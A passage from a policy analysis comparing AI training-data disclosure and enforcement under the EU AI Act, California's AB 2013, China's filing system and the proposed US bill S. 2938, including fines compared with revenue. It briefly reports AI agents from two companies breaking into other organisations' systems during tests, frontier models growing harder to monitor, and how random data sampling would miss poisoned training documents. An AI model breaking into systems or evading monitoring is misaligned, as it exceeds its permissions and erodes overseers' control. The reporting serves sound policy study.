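Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their tests and the results, their attempts to make the model misbehave, and the changes they made through fine-tuning and alignment. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so the Act probably covers a good number of Claude models that the US bill would not.

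Annex XI requires a description of the recipe, not the recipe itself. It also requires the developer's reasons, which S. 2938 doesn't mention, although it does mention code and data. But a written description can repeat its author's mistakes, as a description of Google's misapplied penalty on shortcuts would have done. The documentation also need only be as detailed as is "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room for disagreement.

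Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request any information beyond the standard documents that it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use this power when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.

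Neither article mentions a copy of the training data. The phrase "additional information" might cover one, but a developer could argue that a sample would be enough, since the Act allows officials to request only what is strictly necessary. No court has yet decided what the phrase covers.

The EU can fine AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can fine them for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the EU's enforcement powers apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is headquartered.

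Developers submit some confidential reports to the European Commission without a special request. They send incident reports, safety frameworks and reports on individual models through the Commission's secure channel, EU SEND. A US overseer would need a similar channel, and the EU has shown that one is relatively easy to set up.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, Mätzler says. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

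The Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

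The other set of requests, about compliance with copyright rules, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing Agence Europe, that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

Press reports of the August requests don't give the deadline for replying. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A developer could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request, without risking a fine.

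The EU AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. This slightly supports the case for compulsory disclosure, because the office still thought it needed its legal powers even though the companies were already cooperating.

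By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the questions made public, this is the closest to the training recipe, because how a developer rewards a model's written reasoning can make the model harder to monitor. No public account mentions a request for scoring rules, training logs or training data.

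According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation might fail because of the Act's scope. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype, and legal experts quoted in October doubted that the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will have the same gap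 as S. 2938, which doesn't count internal use as deployment.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If each of the 40 took one company, the 30 or so companies that received the copyright questions would alone occupy most of them. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Those staff would mostly read documents. An overseer that also searched training data and re-ran parts of a training run would need more people, with rarer skills.

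### What the public summaries contain

AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system that Californians can use. It covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain;
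6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data (data written by a model or another program).

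Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer can deal with much of the law by writing yes or no.

The EU template, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more demanding about sources. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe private data, user data and synthetic data. For data collected from the web, they must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. Developers must also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

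A newspaper could therefore find out whether a developer had taken a lot from its website, but an author with a small personal site probably could not. The template is also vague about the size of the training data. The middle of its three ranges for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used thousands of times as much text as the other.

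Even so, the template requires much more than leading developers had been publishing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists five broad groups of training data: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use in training, and data Anthropic generated. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists three: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Neither card lists the individual datasets or gives the amount of text from each group.

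### Who complied before there were fines

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study supported by Mozilla, examines how developers behaved during the year without enforcement. The researchers adapted quality standards from software development to grade the EU summaries, but could find only five, mostly from open projects.

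Four summaries passed, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Apertus received top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model clearly met the legal standard. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary in the required form by March 2026, although some leading developers had included a paragraph or two about data in other documents.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies can summarise their training data, since small open-source teams have done so. They are right about the labour involved, but their argument is less convincing about the commercial cost, because the open-source teams had already chosen to publish their data and gave up nothing by summarising it. One of the three researchers works for Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, but anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

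Some of the summaries may have been lawfully missing, because developers have until August 2027 to provide them for models that were on the market before August 2025. That can't explain why they were missing for newer models, several of which the leading companies released in the following months. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the time between the duty taking effect and the start of enforcement powers. The August requests to developers without summaries suggest that the Commission had noticed.

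California's AB 2013, by contrast, had no one-year grace period. xAI published its short summary before the law took effect, but the court treated the summary as only partial compliance, so meeting the deadline evidently did not settle whether xAI had obeyed the law.

Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, coded 40 laws, judgments and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found that none created a general duty to acknowledge authors whose work a developer used for training. He points out that the published summary is the only routine source of information for EU rights holders who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-outs, and that its form suits regulators better than rights holders.

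Authors have learned more by going to court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. His order put the number of pirated copies at more than seven million, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A summary under AB 2013 could have been truthful while mentioning books and copyright only in general terms. The piracy came to light because a court can make a company produce records, and an overseer's access would be much closer to that power than to a public summary.

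### China's filing system

China has gone further than the EU in making disclosure a condition of release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so.

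Officials inspecting a company can require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its data-labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The company must also provide any technical and data support the officials need, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. As written, these rules let officials obtain much of a company's training recipe in confidence.

Companies do most of the checking themselves. Under a technical standard from 2024, they should have people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% of which must be free of 31 listed risks. The first group of risks is political and includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A sample like this can measure how common forbidden material is, but it would be nearly useless against data poisoning. If 250 planted documents were hidden among 10 billion,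 the sample would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one of them.

The system shows that a state can run compulsory filing for hundreds of AI services without stopping their release. There is no public evidence that its filings have uncovered a dangerous flaw in a model. The system also supports the worry among critics of S. 2938 that an overseer in Washington would look for whatever the government most wants to find.

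### Labels that nobody checks

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone does to ensure that the disclosures are accurate. They illustrate it with US nutrition labels, which inspired many proposals for AI.

Food labels are often somewhat wrong. In 2010, Urban and colleagues measured the calories in 29 restaurant dishes and 10 frozen supermarket meals sold as low in calories. On average, the restaurant dishes contained 18% more calories than stated, and the frozen meals 8% more. US rules tolerate up to 20% more calories than the label states, so many understated labels are legal.

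Urban and colleagues needed only the food and a laboratory for their tests, but checking an AI summary requires access to the training data, which neither the EU template nor AB 2013 gives the public. The EU Act's preamble says that the AI Office should monitor whether developers have published summaries without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

Confidential disclosure would narrow this gap only if the overseer used its access. The Annex XI documents are also the developer's own account, and an official who only reads them has not verified them. In an open letter in November, three European think tanks and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and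 test results.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies comply and whether regulators enforce the law. Blankvoort and colleagues found that OpenAI had published no summary, which anyone could verify. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report of an incident involving a wiki in Graz but would not give the date. The Act requires such reports without undue delay, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had been late or whether the Commission had excused a late report. An overseer could avoid this problem by publishing the dates of its requests and of companies' replies, which would reveal nothing about a training recipe.

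### Whether disclosure changes anything

Even an accurate disclosure may not change what a company does or what the public understands, which Shen and colleagues call the outcome gap. They cite research on 18 disclosure policies, which found that loopholes and poor information often made the policies ineffective or even counterproductive. They also cite work showing that most people neither understand nor use the information companies must give them.

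Food labels offer the best evidence, and it is encouraging. Shangguan and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies in 2019 and found that labelling reduced the calories people consumed by about 7%. Manufacturers responded more strongly in one respect, cutting the artificial trans fat in their products by 64%. A company may change a product because it expects a bad label to embarrass it, even if few shoppers read labels.

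Trans fat labels gave a number, lower was clearly better, and manufacturers had substitutes. Most AI disclosures lack these features. A developer that reports using copyrighted material gives the same answer as nearly all its competitors, so it has nothing to improve. A figure such as the share of training changes that a human expert reviewed would work more like a trans fat label, because companies could compete to raise it.

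The finding that ordinary people ignore disclosures is no objection to confidential disclosure, because an expert overseer doesn't rely on public embarrassment or consumers' choices. But the overseer must be able to act on what it reads. The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, whereas under S. 2938 the Energy Department could not block a compliant developer's release.

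Orr argues that dataset laws hide the practices, standards and reasons behind a system, which explains another limit of the summaries. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether it cleaned its data and for what purpose. "To remove low-quality text" would be a fair answer. But the important choice is what counts as low quality, and developers usually leave that to a program trained on examples of good writing. If those examples came mostly from encyclopedias and textbooks, the program may discard a great deal of ordinary people's writing, and readers would not learn this from the summary.

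An overseer with the code and the examples could find this out, but might not learn the reason for the choice. Annex XI covers reasons better than either public summary because it requires companies to explain key design choices, although their written explanations may be tidier than their actual reasoning.

### Fines compared with revenue

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, which is roughly $137 million a day. The table compares this revenue with the penalties for failing to disclose.

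| Law | Penalty | Compared with OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation if the state sues under its unfair competition law | Less than two seconds of revenue per violation |
| SB 53, California's safety framework law | Up to $1 million per violation | About ten minutes per violation |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | At least $1 million a day | 0.7% of each day's revenue |
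| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Up to $1.5 billion, or 11 days |

The S. 2938 figure is a minimum and the others are maximums, so a US court could impose much more. At the minimum rate, OpenAI could refuse for just over four years before owing $1.5 billion.

The EU fine is smaller in practice for a company growing as fast as OpenAI, because the Act bases it on the previous financial year's revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, so the Commission could have fined it at most around $390 million in 2026. That is close to the $365 million that a year's refusal would cost at the minimum rate under S. 2938.

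Whether fines of this size deter a company depends on what it would lose by complying. If a leaked recipe could save a rival around a billion dollars on one training run, a developer that distrusted the overseer's security might prefer to pay $365 million a year and keep the recipe secret. Raising the fine would strengthen the incentive to comply, and so would improving the overseer's security, because a leak would be less likely.

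A ban on deployment makes refusal much more expensive. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by a tenth, each day's delay would cost the company about $13.7 million, nearly fourteen times the minimum daily fine. The loss could be larger if a competitor won over customers during the delay. A ban also works on a developer with so little revenue that a fine of 3% of turnover would be trivial.

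Under S. 2938, a developer could not release a model until it had complied, so delay would hurt the developer from the first day. The AI Office, by contrast, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but normally only after a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, as Cornelißen explains. The European Commission describes informal talks as its "first tool of choice". A developer that drags out the talks can keep selling its model, and by the time the Commission orders a withdrawal, customers may depend on the model and object to losing it.

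A ban has little force against a model a company uses only internally, and withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. For these models, a fine based on turnover is the stronger threat, if the law covers them.
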